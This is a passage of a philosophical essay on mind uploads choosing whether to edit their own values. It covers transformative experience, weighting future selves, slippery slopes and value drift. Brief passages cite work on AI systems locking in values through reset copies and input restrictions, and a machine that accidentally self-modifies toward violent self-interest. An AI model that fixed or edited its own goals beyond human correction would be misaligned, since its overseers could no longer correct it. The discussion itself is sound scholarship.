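The writer David Berreby reports a different objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, that someone can sensibly predict no change in any particular favourite and still be almost certain that at least one will change. Suppose Ruth has a 60% chance of keeping each of five favourites (food, music, hobby, holiday and friend) for the next decade, and that these chances are independent. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, but the chance that all five will is 0.6⁵, or about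 8%. Berreby adds that only one of the studies, the one on personality, compared the same kind of judgement about the past and the future.

These objections weaken the claim about preferences more than the claim about personality, where participants estimated the amount of change directly. They also leave a practical problem for an upload. Even if Ruth knows that she will change somehow, she can't name the changes, so she will probably compare the edited version of herself with who she is today.

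### Staying in the machine

Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted for the rest of your life, while you floated in a tank believing they were real. Most people say they would not plug in. Nozick concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. Plugging in would change a person's circumstances more than her character, but later experiments on this choice are relevant to any offer to replace a familiar life with an unfamiliar one.

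*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) argues that psychological factors such as risk aversion and status quo bias, a preference for things to stay as they are, may explain the refusals. De Brigard had tested this idea in 2010 by asking 72 American students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and to say whether they would leave. If people refuse the original offer only because they want to live in reality, nearly everyone should choose to leave.

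| What students learned about their real life | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They were prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

Half of the students turned down reality even when it came with a fortune. But if they had cared only about keeping their present life, nearly all would have turned it down. Attachment to the life people already have seems to explain part of the original refusals, and a concern for reality may explain some of the rest.

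Some of what looks like bias may be loyalty to other people. A student who leaves the machine loses everyone she thought she knew, and she could reasonably care about that even after learning that they were simulated. Dan Weijers therefore tried to design a fairer test in 2014. He asked participants to advise a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, so neither kind of life was the familiar one. He also told them to ignore the effects on the stranger's family and friends. Participants were fairly evenly divided, and so much less opposed to the machine than people usually are when they respond to Nozick's thought experiment, although people may also choose differently for a stranger than for themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses another reply, the expertise objection, which holds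 that the untrained judgements of survey participants should not count against those of philosophers. This objection has some force if the question is what makes a life go well, but none if the question is what ordinary people would choose.

To apply De Brigard's reversal to Ruth, suppose the company told her that it had damped her grief for her mother years ago, at her request, and offered to restore it. If she refused both to restore the old grief and to remove the new one, she would be favouring her present state in both cases. She might have good reasons for treating the two griefs differently, but she would need to say what they were.

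Status quo bias, reasonable or not, would make an upload cautious about edits, but it would not keep the upload close to the person it began as. Once the upload got used to an edit, the edited state would be the familiar one, and the same bias would make it reluctant to go back.

### The people who would upload

Uploads would not be a random sample of humanity. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) examined who approves of uploading in four studies with 952 participants in total. Participants read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one. When the machines finish, his body collapses and he wakes up inside a computer. People who valued purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned him more. Science fiction fans and people who were anxious about death approved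 more. It made no important difference whether his mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee.

Approval of uploading also varies with religious belief. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, gave a similar story to 1,007 English speakers, who rated their approval from 1 to 7. Approval averaged 4.6 among people who thought death ends the conscious personality, 4.2 among the uncertain and 3.9 among believers in an afterlife. People who felt their own existence mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less, whatever they believed about death, though the correlation was weak (−0.19). Laakasuo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, also with 1,007 participants, found that Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, was associated with more favourable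 views of uploading, but psychopathy was not.

All of these participants were judging a scientist's decision. People can approve of a choice they wouldn't make themselves, so approval is only a rough guide to who would volunteer. If it is a guide at all, the first uploads would include a higher proportion of atheists and science-fiction readers than the general population, and perhaps of manipulators. Such people might find self-modification less shocking than most. But those who uploaded because they were afraid of dying might be unusually careful about any edit they thought could end their existence. And a manipulator who wants to get his own way has no special reason to welcome an edit to that desire. The studies did not cover changes after uploading, so they can't show whether the first uploads would be more open to self-modification or more cautious about it.

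Uploads could also try a change on a copy first or return to a saved state, unlike people taking a pill. This would remove some reasons for caution that have nothing to do with identity, and familiarity might remove others. Schelle and colleagues found that people who had used drugs to improve their thinking worried less about safety and fairness than people who had not. Perhaps less worried people are more likely to try the drugs, or perhaps trying them reduces worry. If it does, the attitudes of people who have never met an edited mind would poorly predict attitudes in a society where such minds are common.

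A survey also records one answer to one offer, whereas an upload might live for centuries and receive thousands of offers. If Ruth had a 95% chance of refusing each offer, and her answers were independent, she would have less than a 1% chance of refusing a hundred in a row. In practice her answers would not be independent, because someone who refuses on principle will tend to refuse every time. For uploads, the number of people with a settled rule against a kind of edit therefore matters more than the number who would turn down any one edit. Existing surveys do not measure how many people have such a rule.

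## Choosing an experience that will change the chooser

Most people who turn down a pill have some idea of what it would do to them. Ruth lived for decades without this grief, so she can roughly imagine being rid of it. But an upload might be offered experiences unlike anything in a human life. Hanson thinks ems could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching areas of their brains into matching states of activity. Suppose forty uploads have linked themselves permanently in this way, so that each feels the others' moods as directly as her own, and they invite Ruth to join. They all say it is the best thing they ever did, and that they can't explain it to an outsider. Most of them now care more about the group than about anyone outside it, including their families.

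### What only a vampire knows

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences like this transformative. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. A painless bite would give you immortal strength and new senses, but you would have to avoid sunlight and drink the blood of cows and chickens. Your friends, who used to live much as you do, have all accepted. They say they would never go back, but that a human can't know what being a vampire is like.

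The bite would teach you something you could not learn without it, which Paul calls an epistemic transformation. It would also change what you care about most, which she calls a personal transformation. Some experiences are only epistemically transformative, and Paul's example is tasting a durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. Someone who has never tried one can't choose between durian and pineapple by asking which taste she prefers, but so little depends on the choice that she could toss a coin. Having a first child, Paul argues, transforms people in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* mentions Edna Ullmann-Margalit as a forerunner. She argued in 2006 that big decisions fall outside rationality because they tend to change the person who makes them.

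Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Ruth can't easily do this because people ordinarily judge an outcome by imagining themselves in it. She can't imagine feeling forty other people's moods, so she has no value to multiply. A review of Paul's *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this the argument from radical ignorance.

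Even if Ruth learned how much membership was worth to her, she would face a second problem, because joining would change how she valued it. Krister Bykvist describes the same difficulty for someone considering parenthood, who could decide using either her current career-driven values or the family-oriented values she expects to have later.

### Estimating what one cannot imagine

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends a reply to the argument from ignorance that several other philosophers have also made. Ruth doesn't need to know what joining is like. She only needs to know how much she would value it, and she can be uncertain about that in the same way that she can be uncertain about the weather. Pettigrew's own example is whether to adopt a child, which he had been trying to decide for over a decade. He imagines learning that 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60%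 at 3 and 30% at −12. If he had no other clue about which group he would belong to, parenthood would on average be worth

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

He should then adopt only if he valued remaining childless at less than −0.8.

Paul accepts that a person could make this calculation, but says it would alienate him from his own decision, because the figures describe what other people value. Pettigrew answers that the person would be using the figures as evidence about himself, which is different from deferring to the majority about what is right. Sarah Moss also objects, arguing that rational decisions must rest on opinions that amount to knowledge, and that statistics about other parents don't give him knowledge of his own case. This standard is demanding, since patients often have nothing better than statistics about other patients when they choose a medical treatment.

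The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the psychologist Paul Bloom among those who think testimony can be enough for a rational choice. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) agrees with Bloom that people should listen to the evidence about what will make them happy, but she points out that people also seem happy after a frontal lobotomy, and that this is no reason to have one. If an experience makes people approve of it, their approval is not independent evidence that they were right to choose it. Better surveys could reduce Ruth's ignorance, but she would still have to decide whether to choose by her present values or by those she would have as a member.

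### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that people should decide by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. Someone who eats a durian to find out how it tastes doesn't need to know whether she will like it. Similarly, Ruth could join because she wants to discover that way of living, or refuse because she prefers to stay as she is. On this view, a woman who decides against having children may not be making a mistake, even if she would have been happier as a parent.

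Pettigrew objects that discovering the taste of durian and eating durian for the first time are the same event, so the new description leaves the options unchanged. The only difference is that the chooser now ignores every consideration except the value of a new experience. He says she could just as well ignore everything except morality, or ignore only the one thing she can't know.

His objection seems right if discovery is supposed to be Ruth's only reason. She knows that members of the group neglect their families, and it would be strange to disregard that because she can't imagine how membership feels. Paul's 2019 version is easier to defend because it treats the decision as a choice about what kind of person to be, and Ruth can use all her present values to make that choice. But if she is both curious about the group and attached to her sister, the proposal gives her no way to weigh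 one against the other.

### Counting the later self

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew treats himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The present self decides for them all, much as a chief executive decides for a company. To compare two options, he calculates, for each one, a weighted average of the values his selves would place on the resulting life.

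One of his examples is Aneri, who can become either a police officer or a conservation officer. She rates conservation work at 6 and police work at 2, because police work would give her little independence. But she knows that police training tends to make people value conformity, and that she would come to rate police work at 18. If her later self has weight *w*, police work is worth 18*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + 16*w*, which is more than 6 when *w* is more than 1/4.

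Pettigrew thinks that rationality places few limits on how much weight a chooser gives their different selves. Following Parfit, he suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of the chooser's memories, beliefs and values. He rejects the idea that rationality requires equal weights, partly because they would sometimes make learning to love an oppressive society a better choice than trying to reform it.

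His method also rules out a common justification for a choice, "I'll be glad I did it". He imagines two pills. The first makes people love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. The second makes them hate both, but hate the chocolate slightly less. The cafeteria serves sorbet with the first pill and chocolate with the second. Anyone who takes the second pill will be glad to have chocolate instead of sorbet, but the first menu is better because it provides a dessert the diner will love. For the same reason, Ruth can't rely on the fact that every member is glad to have joined. She needs to compare how good her life would seem to her as a member with how good it would seem if she had stayed out.

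If the weights depend on connectedness, Ruth's preferences may reverse as time passes, an objection Arif Ahmed raised against Parfit. Some of her psychological links fade within minutes, such as her memory of scratching her nose, while others last for years. She will therefore care much less about a pleasure an hour from now than about one a minute from now, but almost equally about two pleasures an hour apart next year. When next year comes, the hour between them will matter much more to her, so she may switch her preference. A trader could profit from the switch and leave her worse off than if she had never traded. Pettigrew accepts that this can happen but denies that it makes her irrational.

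He also admits that his method can give different answers depending on how finely the outcomes are described. In one example, adopting a child called Sophie is worth 2 and not adopting her is worth 1. But if he distinguishes between Sophie being an introvert and being an extrovert, and his tastes would shift as he learned which she was, the value of adopting falls to 0. He replies that there is a correct level of detail for describing outcomes.

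### How close the later self has to be

A simpler rule gives the present self's rating a weight of 1 and the later self's rating a weight of *c*, the degree of psychological connectedness between them. If all the links survive, *c* is 1. Suppose that Ruth would rate life outside the group at 5 both now and later. She rates joining at 2 now but would rate it at 10 afterwards. Ignoring the changes that ordinary life would bring, the totals are:

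| Option | Present self | Later self | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 5 | 5 × 1 | 10 |
| Join | 2 | 10 × *c* | 2 + 10*c* |

Joining is the better choice only if *c* is above 0.8. If Ruth joined through a series of edits that each kept 99% of her remaining links, she could accept 22 edits but not 23, because the 23rd would bring *c* below 0.8.

Pettigrew's method requires the weights to add up to 1, so each total is divided by the sum of its weights. Staying out is then worth 5, and joining is worth (2 + 10*c*)/(1 + *c*), which is more than 5 if *c* is above 0.6. The thresholds differ because the simple rule treats lost connectedness as bad in itself. Suppose that both selves rated joining at 5, and that joining would leave Ruth with a tenth of her links. Both options would then average 5, so Pettigrew's method would make her indifferent. The simple rule would give joining a total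 of 5.5, compared with 10 for staying out. The simple rule therefore suits someone who wants to remain who she is, while Pettigrew's method suits someone who mainly wants each of her selves to be satisfied.

With fixed weights, a seller could exploit either rule by making the later self more enthusiastic. If Ruth would rate membership at 100 after joining, the simple rule would require only 8% of her links to survive. Pettigrew's weights offer some protection because they depend partly on shared values, so the later self's weight shrinks as her ratings move away from the present self's. His example is Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that he will later want to give it to his children. Fernando doesn't have to give in to his older self, however strongly that self would want this. By the same reasoning, the jump in Ruth's rating from 2 to 10 is already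 a reason to give her later self less weight. It would also be hard to tell whether the edit had improved her life or merely made her use higher numbers.

Jeff McMahan applies a similar discount in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He argues that a person's reason to care now about a future good, which he calls her time-relative interest in it, is stronger if the good is greater and weaker if her mind now has fewer ties to the mind that will enjoy it. McMahan imagines a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill him painlessly within five years. A treatment would give him about sixty years of happy life, but would erase his memories and radically change his character and values. McMahan expects many people to be doubtful about taking it. If we count only the years, the treatment is better as long as he values each of the sixty years at more than 5/60, or about 8%, of an undiscounted year.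 To refuse on these grounds, he would have to think he had very little connection to the man who would live those years.

McMahan considers how good the later life would be for the person, whereas Pettigrew considers how highly the later self would value it. On McMahan's view, therefore, enthusiasm produced by the edit would strengthen Ruth's time-relative interest only if it made her life better.

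Another view is that a change benefits someone only if her gain in welfare is greater than her loss of identity. If we treat Ruth's ratings as measures of welfare, joining raises the total from 10 to 12 before any discount, so it benefits her only if her loss of identity is less than 2. If that loss is 10(1 − *c*), the result is the same as under the simple rule. But Ruth might give her identity more weight, however pleasant her later life would be. If losing all her links counted as a loss of 20, and losing some of them counted proportionately, she should join only if *c* is above 0.9. The view doesn't specify how much weight identity should have.

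### Working towards a value

So far Ruth has had to decide all at once, using values she either has or lacks. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people can also acquire values gradually and on purpose. A student who takes a class in classical music may suspect that the music is worth loving but be unable to hear why yet, so she might promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony. Callard calls the student's reason for listening proleptic, meaning that she acts on a partial grasp of a value and knows that it is partial. As she learns to hear more in the music, she better understands why she was right to listen.

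Giang, one of Pettigrew's characters, is in a similar position. He values seriousness and sees no point in frivolity, but he wishes he valued frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. He expects to become more like her if they spend more time together. He may currently place little value on a frivolous evening, but he also currently wants to become someone who would enjoy one.

Ruth could approach the group in the same way, perhaps by linking with one member for an hour a week and seeing whether she began to value that kind of closeness. At each stage she would understand a little more of what she was working towards, and she could stop. An overnight edit would give her the value without this learning, so on Callard's account she would not have acquired it through aspiration.

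Gradual learning has its own risk, because a cult recruit may also feel that each meeting helps him understand something he could not see before. If the weekly sessions made Ruth less attached to her sister, she might mistake that for progress. She would need a check besides her growing enthusiasm, such as asking her sister what had changed.

### Sending a copy first

Unlike Paul's would-be vampire, Ruth can copy herself and let the copy join the group for a month. The copy's report would still be testimony, so it would not teach Ruth what membership is like. But it would come from someone who had exactly Ruth's memories and character when the trial began, which largely answers Paul's complaint about relying on other people's reactions.

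The trial could be very valuable. Suppose Pettigrew's figures for parenthood applied to joining the group, and Ruth rated staying out at 0. Joining without a trial would be worth −0.8 on average, so she should refuse. If a copy could tell her beforehand which rating she would give, she would join only if it was positive. Her average result would then be 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3, or 2.8.

That calculation assumes that Ruth should use the copy's rating, and Paul's lobotomy example shows why she may be wrong to. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that joining would be good by her present values. Suppose also that the link makes nearly everyone enthusiastic, so the copy would praise joining 95% of the time if it was good by those values and 90% of the time if it was bad. Praise should then raise Ruth's confidence only to about 51%. A complaint would be stronger evidence, and should lower her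 confidence to about 33%.

In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. If we test a nudge by whether people judge it legitimate afterwards, it may pass only because it changed their values.

Ruth would do better to ask the copy for facts that she can judge for herself, such as how often the copy called their sister and whether she kept a promise to visit a sick friend. An outside observer could help, because the copy might not notice what she had neglected. It also matters when Ruth asks. After an hour, the copy might know what the link feels like and still have nearly all of Ruth's values, so her opinion would be worth more than after a year. But Ruth could not learn from an hour's trial what a year in the group would do to her.

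### A safe that returns one bit

Hanson describes a technique that might help, although he suggests it for a different purpose. When an em wants to persuade another without revealing a secret, short-lived copies of both can go into a "safe" and talk freely. Only one bit, such as a yes or a no, comes out. From it, the other em can learn that she would agree if she knew the secret.

Ruth could put the copy who had joined the group into a safe with a fresh copy who had not. The fresh copy would ask questions for a week and then send out only a yes or a no, so the private feelings of the group's members would stay inside. Ruth would get a verdict from someone who began the week with her present values and had heard everything the other copy could explain.

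But the copy who joined knows Ruth's weaknesses and may want her to accept, so the fresh copy might say yes for bad reasons. A week of intimate conversation could also change the fresh copy's values. Ruth would receive only the answer, so she could not detect either problem. Repeating the test in ten safes wouldn't help much, because ten identical copies would tend to make the same mistakes. A full report would let her check the reasons, but it would reveal the group's secrets and expose her to the same persuasion.

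### The copy who wants to continue

Hanson's ems accept the end of a short-lived copy, and this is easier if the original carries on with whatever the copy cared about. A new copy can expect Ruth to look after their sister and finish their projects. But the copy who joined may have come to love forty people whom Ruth hardly knows, and if Ruth refuses to join, nobody will continue the copy's friendships with them.

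Ruth could make ending the copy a condition of the trial and agree to it before she is copied. The copy would remember agreeing, much as Parfit's older nobleman remembers signing away his land, but her values would have changed since. On McMahan's account, she would have a strong interest in continuing, however far she had moved away from Ruth, because her present mind would be closely tied to the mind she would have tomorrow.

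Hanson expects that ems will usually have a right to suicide, but the copy needs a right to go on living. He also points out that slow retirement is very cheap. Ruth could run the copy at a thousandth of human speed for about a thousandth of the cost. However, the copy would take 83 years to live through a month and could hardly share her moods with friends living a thousand times faster.

Ruth also has a selfish reason to settle the copy's future before the trial. If the copy expects to end unless Ruth joins, the copy has a reason to recommend joining even if she thinks Ruth shouldn't. Ruth could remove this incentive by promising to keep the copy running at full speed whatever the copy reports. But then the trial would create a permanent member of the group, even if Ruth decided not to join.

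## How small changes add up, and how uploads could stop them

Suppose Ruth decides never to join the group, but sees no harm in linking with one of its members for an hour a week. She enjoys it, and a year later adding a second hour seems like a small change. If each hour makes her care a little more about the group, then by the time she considers a tenth, she no longer has quite the same values as when she ruled out joining. She could drift into full membership without facing the original offer again.

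### A million dollars a pill

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2012), gives an example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, even for $1 million. Then someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He would still be a pacifist with 99% of his reluctance, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. The seller then repeats the offer.

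Alexander supposes that Gandhi, after sober thought, would take five pills and stop at 95% of his original reluctance to murder, perhaps the lowest level at which he could be sure of remaining a pacifist in practice. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95%. He still doesn't want to become a murderer, but falling to 90% bothers him less than it bothered the original Gandhi. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is five points less reluctant, he takes five more pills, then another five, and eventually goes on a rampage through Delhi.

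This example uses invented numbers to show how the earlier and later selves disagree. Suppose each pill is worth 1 for the lives its money saves, and ending up *n* points below the man who is judging does *n*²/10 of harm. Then *n* pills are worth *n* − *n*²/10 to him, which is highest at five pills.

| Pills taken in all | Worth to the original Gandhi | Worth to Gandhi after five pills, counting from there |
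|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 15 | −7.5 | 0 |
| 20 | −20 | −7.5 |

The original Gandhi thinks the second five pills would cancel everything he gained from the first five, but once he has taken the first five, he thinks the next five are just as good a deal. The shift begins with the first pill, which moves his preferred stopping point from 95% to 94%. Each further pill lowers it by another point, so he is always five pills away from where he means to stop. The original Gandhi would value taking all hundred pills at −900.

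He goes this far only if he fails to predict his later selves. Suppose each of them can predict the rest perfectly and refuses any pill that gains him nothing. A Gandhi with nine pills left would take them all, since they are worth 0.9 to him. With ten left, he would foresee taking all ten for no gain, so he would refuse. A Gandhi with eleven left could therefore take one pill, knowing that his next self would refuse the rest. The pattern repeats every ten pills, so the original Gandhi, with a hundred left, refuses the first. His foresight prevents the massacre, but he loses the 2.5 he could have gained by stopping at five.

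To get the 2.5, Gandhi has to commit himself in advance. Alexander suggests that he swear to take only five pills or, if he doesn't trust his oath, give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. After five pills, Gandhi will want to move the limit to 90%, but it will be too late. In the numbers above, five more pills are worth 2.5 to him, so the possessions must be worth more than that. He must also still care about them after taking the pills. If he had pledged a gift to a peace charity, he might no longer mind losing it after a few pills.

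Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate on an option because it stands out. In Alexander's example, he is playing a computer game and means to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem almost harmless, and they seem just as harmless at 12:10. He stops only if he sees the choice as stopping at midnight or probably playing all night. Midnight works because it is a round number, whereas 12:10 would be hard to defend. Nothing similar separates the fifth pill from the sixth, so Gandhi needs his friend. Ruth, likewise, would find it easier to keep a rule against all linking than a limit of three hours a week.

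### Changes that nobody offered

Gandhi knows what each pill does and agrees to take it, but values can also drift through ordinary experience, without any such choice. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines whether advanced AI could hold a society's values fixed for millions of years. It suggests that an artificial mind might keep its goals separate from the rest of its thinking, so that it could learn without changing them. Humans seem to store values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought spread through the whole mind, and uploads would inherit this arrangement. This makes it hard to be confident that new experiences won't change an upload's values.

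Drift may also be slower than a series of pills. Gandhi's pills all push him the same way, so a hundred of them take him a hundred times as far as one. If experience moves one of Ruth's values by one unit a year in a random direction, she will typically be about 10 units from where she started after a century, and 100 units after ten thousand years, because the distance grows with the square root of the time. A kilo-em would live through those ten thousand years in ten calendar years. But experience often isn't random. If Ruth spent a century among people who prized ambition, they would push her the same way every year without meaning to.

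Enhancements can have side effects too. In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, Suber (2002) asks whether you would trust yourself with the power to modify your own deep structure. He imagines a machine that tries to make itself less narcissistic and more considerate, but accidentally makes itself want to advance its own ends at others' expense, even by violence. He contrasts it with a machine that goes looking for joy and decides along the way that tranquillity is better, a change he is willing to call learning.

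A promise to stop after five pills would not protect Ruth from drift or side effects, because these can change her values without her deciding to take a sixth. She would have to notice that her values had changed, and an edit or a century of experience might also have changed how she judged the evidence.

### Minds that have to work along the way

In the Gandhi example, the seller can always supply another pill, but many changes to a mind may be impossible to make in small steps. Yudkowsky explains why in *Changing Emotions* (2009), using the example of a man who becomes a woman in brain as well as body. He thinks people underestimate the task because they can describe it in two words, as if the brain had a single setting to flip. Even a week in a female body would require new sensory and motor maps, and a martial artist would lose his skill unless someone adapted it. Yudkowsky thinks a full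 change would rearrange billions of neurons. If it happened to him overnight, he would not call the woman who woke up "me".

Making the change gradually raises a new difficulty. Yudkowsky argues that evolution produced male and female brains that each work as a whole, but did not select for working mixtures of the two. Engineers would have to design every intermediate stage, and might have to rebuild other parts of the brain to keep it working during the transition.

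Memory is a further obstacle. A memory is a record of activity in particular circuits, so if those circuits have changed, the new brain may be unable to interpret it. Yudkowsky proposes keeping the old circuits beside the new ones, so that the woman could recall the man's experiences as he had them. But her brain would then be more complex than any man's or woman's, so she would have to leave the range of human minds to remain the same person. If she later became a man again, he would have to keep both sets of circuits to remember having been her.

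A mind can work well and still be out of reach because the minds on the way to it don't function. Yudkowsky's example is easier than most in one respect, because billions of women already show that the resulting kind of mind works and has a place in society. A wholly new kind of mind would have no such precedent. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, people have altered their brains in so many directions that different groups can no longer understand one another, and a community of "bridgers" remodel themselves into a chain of intermediates. Every mind in that chain is one somebody can live with, which Yudkowsky thinks we can't take for granted.

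Many readers challenged Yudkowsky's assumptions. A trans woman replied that we should not presume gendered behaviour is innate. In her experience, gender identity works like any other social identity, and she compared changing it to changing religion. Yudkowsky answered that the evidence for inborn sex differences is clear, and that the distress of people whose brains and bodies don't match supports it. A bisexual man thought the differences were much smaller than Yudkowsky suggested, and found it easier to imagine himself as a woman than as a hardcore social conservative. Someone else pointed out that becoming a woman is different from becoming a typical woman, or the woman one would have been if born female. If these readers are right, a man becoming a woman would be a smaller and safer change than Yudkowsky says, though his argument would still apply to any edit that needs new circuits.

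Others rejected his strict view of identity. One said there is no objective fact about whether someone is the same person after such a change, and advised anyone who wanted to try it to "just decide that it's still you". Another doubted that memory needs a second set of circuits, since he could remember being disgusted by things that no longer disgusted him. But he remembered the disgust as a fact about his past, and Ruth might want more than that from her memories of her friend.

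The most relevant testimony comes from a reader a few years into gender transition, who had to relearn how to run after starting hormones and for about a year had an inner map of the body that no longer matched it. Once the map matched again, the reader could not remember what the old body had felt like, although the memories were otherwise intact. Another reader said many small changes from hormones had added up to an almost completely different person, while a third, who had chosen castration, reported no such feeling. These are only a few self-reports, but the lost bodily memories are a mild case of what Yudkowsky predicted.

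### Which step to forbid

Gandhi knows that the pills make him worse by his own standards. A mind may also drift from its original values through steps that each look like an improvement. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagines a series of versions of himself, beginning with one who wants to be more altruistic. Later versions extend their concern to all sentient creatures, then to all living things because the boundary of sentience is unclear, and eventually to everything. He is criticizing the proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they were wiser and more like the people they wished to be.

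In the comments, Yudkowsky imagines giving this series to an AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. Readers disagreed. One chose the first step, because "more altruistic" is too vague a goal to preserve what the man values. Another chose the last, because all the others had some reason behind them. A third imagined asking the AI to make him clever enough to answer, and the AI asking him in return for a rule to tell safe upgrades from unsafe ones.

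If no single step is clearly wrong, a mind can protect itself only by limiting how much it changes in total. To do that, it must compare each new version with the first, not the previous one. Ruth's archive of saved states makes this comparison possible.

### Asking an earlier self

Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution staffed by AI systems or emulations might guard against drift in its values. When it faces an unfamiliar problem or an important decision, it starts a completely reset mind with the original values. That mind has had no chance to drift, so the institution only needs to tell it what it must know to judge the case. Because the briefing might influence the mind's judgment, the institution can start several copies, brief them differently, let some advise on how to brief the others, and then have them discuss the question together.

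Briefing the saved version is still the weak point. If Ruth consults last month's version of herself about the group, an afternoon's conversation may be enough. But if she is eight hundred years old and wants advice about an emotion that nobody had when she was scanned, the saved Ruth might need decades of study to understand the question, and those decades could change her values too. Each consultation also brings to life a person who must afterwards either stop or go on living.

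Finnveden and colleagues also suggest putting a decision to many minds with slightly different histories and taking a majority vote. This works well against random drift. If each mind independently has a 60% chance of reaching the decision that the original values support, a majority of 11 minds reaches it about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Voting doesn't correct a change that all the voters share, such as one caused by a scanning error or a century living among the same ambitious people.

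A reader of *Changing Emotions* proposes a timer instead. Someone tries a new emotional design for an hour, a year or a century, cannot extend the trial, and returns to the old design with their memories as intact as possible. They can then ask which they would rather be. The reader admits they might still choose a state they consider wrong. If Yudkowsky is right about memory, they might also be unable to remember what the other state was like, and so reject it for lack of evidence.

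All of this depends on the saved states lasting. Suppose each stored bit has one chance in a thousand of flipping between checks. If Ruth keeps three copies and restores each bit to the value most of them hold, a wrong bit survives only if at least two copies fail in the same place, which happens about three times in a million. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that digital error correction could make mistakes extremely unlikely even over billions of years, and that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy copies stored in enough places. More copies would reduce the risk of errors further, but each is one more that a thief could steal. Error correction also protects only the record of Ruth's values, so the running Ruth can still drift away from it.

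### Copies that end before they change

An upload could also avoid drift by never running for long. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The group checks the loyalties of one saved state using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of its software, then makes as many copies as it needs. Each copy agrees to be deleted after a limited time, before its values can diverge, and a fresh copy replaces it.

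Shulman expects some people to accept being deleted and replaced by last night's copy because they agree with Parfit that identity is not what matters. To them, it might seem no worse than waking up with no memory of a night's drinking. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death for her country, provided that another copy takes up their projects.

If Ruth lived this way with a limit of one year, after a thousand years a thousand Ruths would have lived in turn, each at most a year older than the saved state and unable to remember what the others had learned. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests saving a new state once a copy has learned what the work requires, and making further copies from that. But the new state would also include any changes the learning made to the copy's values, so values can drift across a series of saved states as they can over a single life. The group would have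 to repeat its tests on each new state, or return to the original and lose the learning.

The method also preserves bad values as reliably as good ones. Shulman points out that a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of a single saved state, and keep replacing them with fresh ones to prevent ideological drift. It could use them to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to impose permanent totalitarian rule.

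### Limits on what a mind takes in

A mind could avoid ideas that would change it. Finnveden and colleagues write that a sufficiently conservative institution could keep its AI systems away from any input that made them behave unpredictably, and accept cruder answers to the dilemmas this left unsolved. At the extreme, it could ban all reasoning that might lead to drift, which would halt philosophy. It could also stop technological and social progress, but if it did so too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

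For Ruth, a mild version would be to stop talking to members of the group. A stricter one would need someone to read her letters first, which would expose that person to whatever the letters contained. She could give the job to a copy of herself and reset it every evening, but the copy would forget each day's letters and could miss an argument that built up over several weeks.

Egan's *Diaspora* suggests an alternative, since citizens of its software societies can directly alter their own motivations with programs called outlooks. If Ruth ran a program that pushed her motives back whenever they strayed from a chosen setting, she could read anything and talk to anyone without her values drifting. But the program would have to distinguish a value that had worn away from one she had reconsidered for good reasons. Otherwise, she might accept a sound argument and find the next morning that it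 no longer motivated her, because the program had reset her motives.

### Whether a protected mind can still learn

Most of these methods let Ruth learn languages, physics and her neighbours' names, but learning about values is harder to allow. One reader of Armstrong's post suggests keeping the first version of a person to approve every later one. Another objects that a thorough racist would then never approve a version of himself without the racism, even if he would have dropped it after learning more and thinking more clearly. The second reader proposes allowing only two or three steps between a person and the adviser who speaks for their improved self, so that the mind changes only as far at a time as it can foresee. The adviser could later raise or lower that limit.

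A veto may also come too early. Another reader argues that the first self should not reject the last one's values just because they sound absurd, since he hasn't yet heard the reasons for them and his own values may commit him to conclusions he would find even stranger. Children might likewise object if they learned that as adults they would care more about work and less about play. So the first self should at least hear the arguments, and one reader proposes simulating a debate between the two. Someone would then have to decide which methods of persuasion are allowed, because the later self might be clever enough to hypnotise the earlier one and might see nothing wrong with it.

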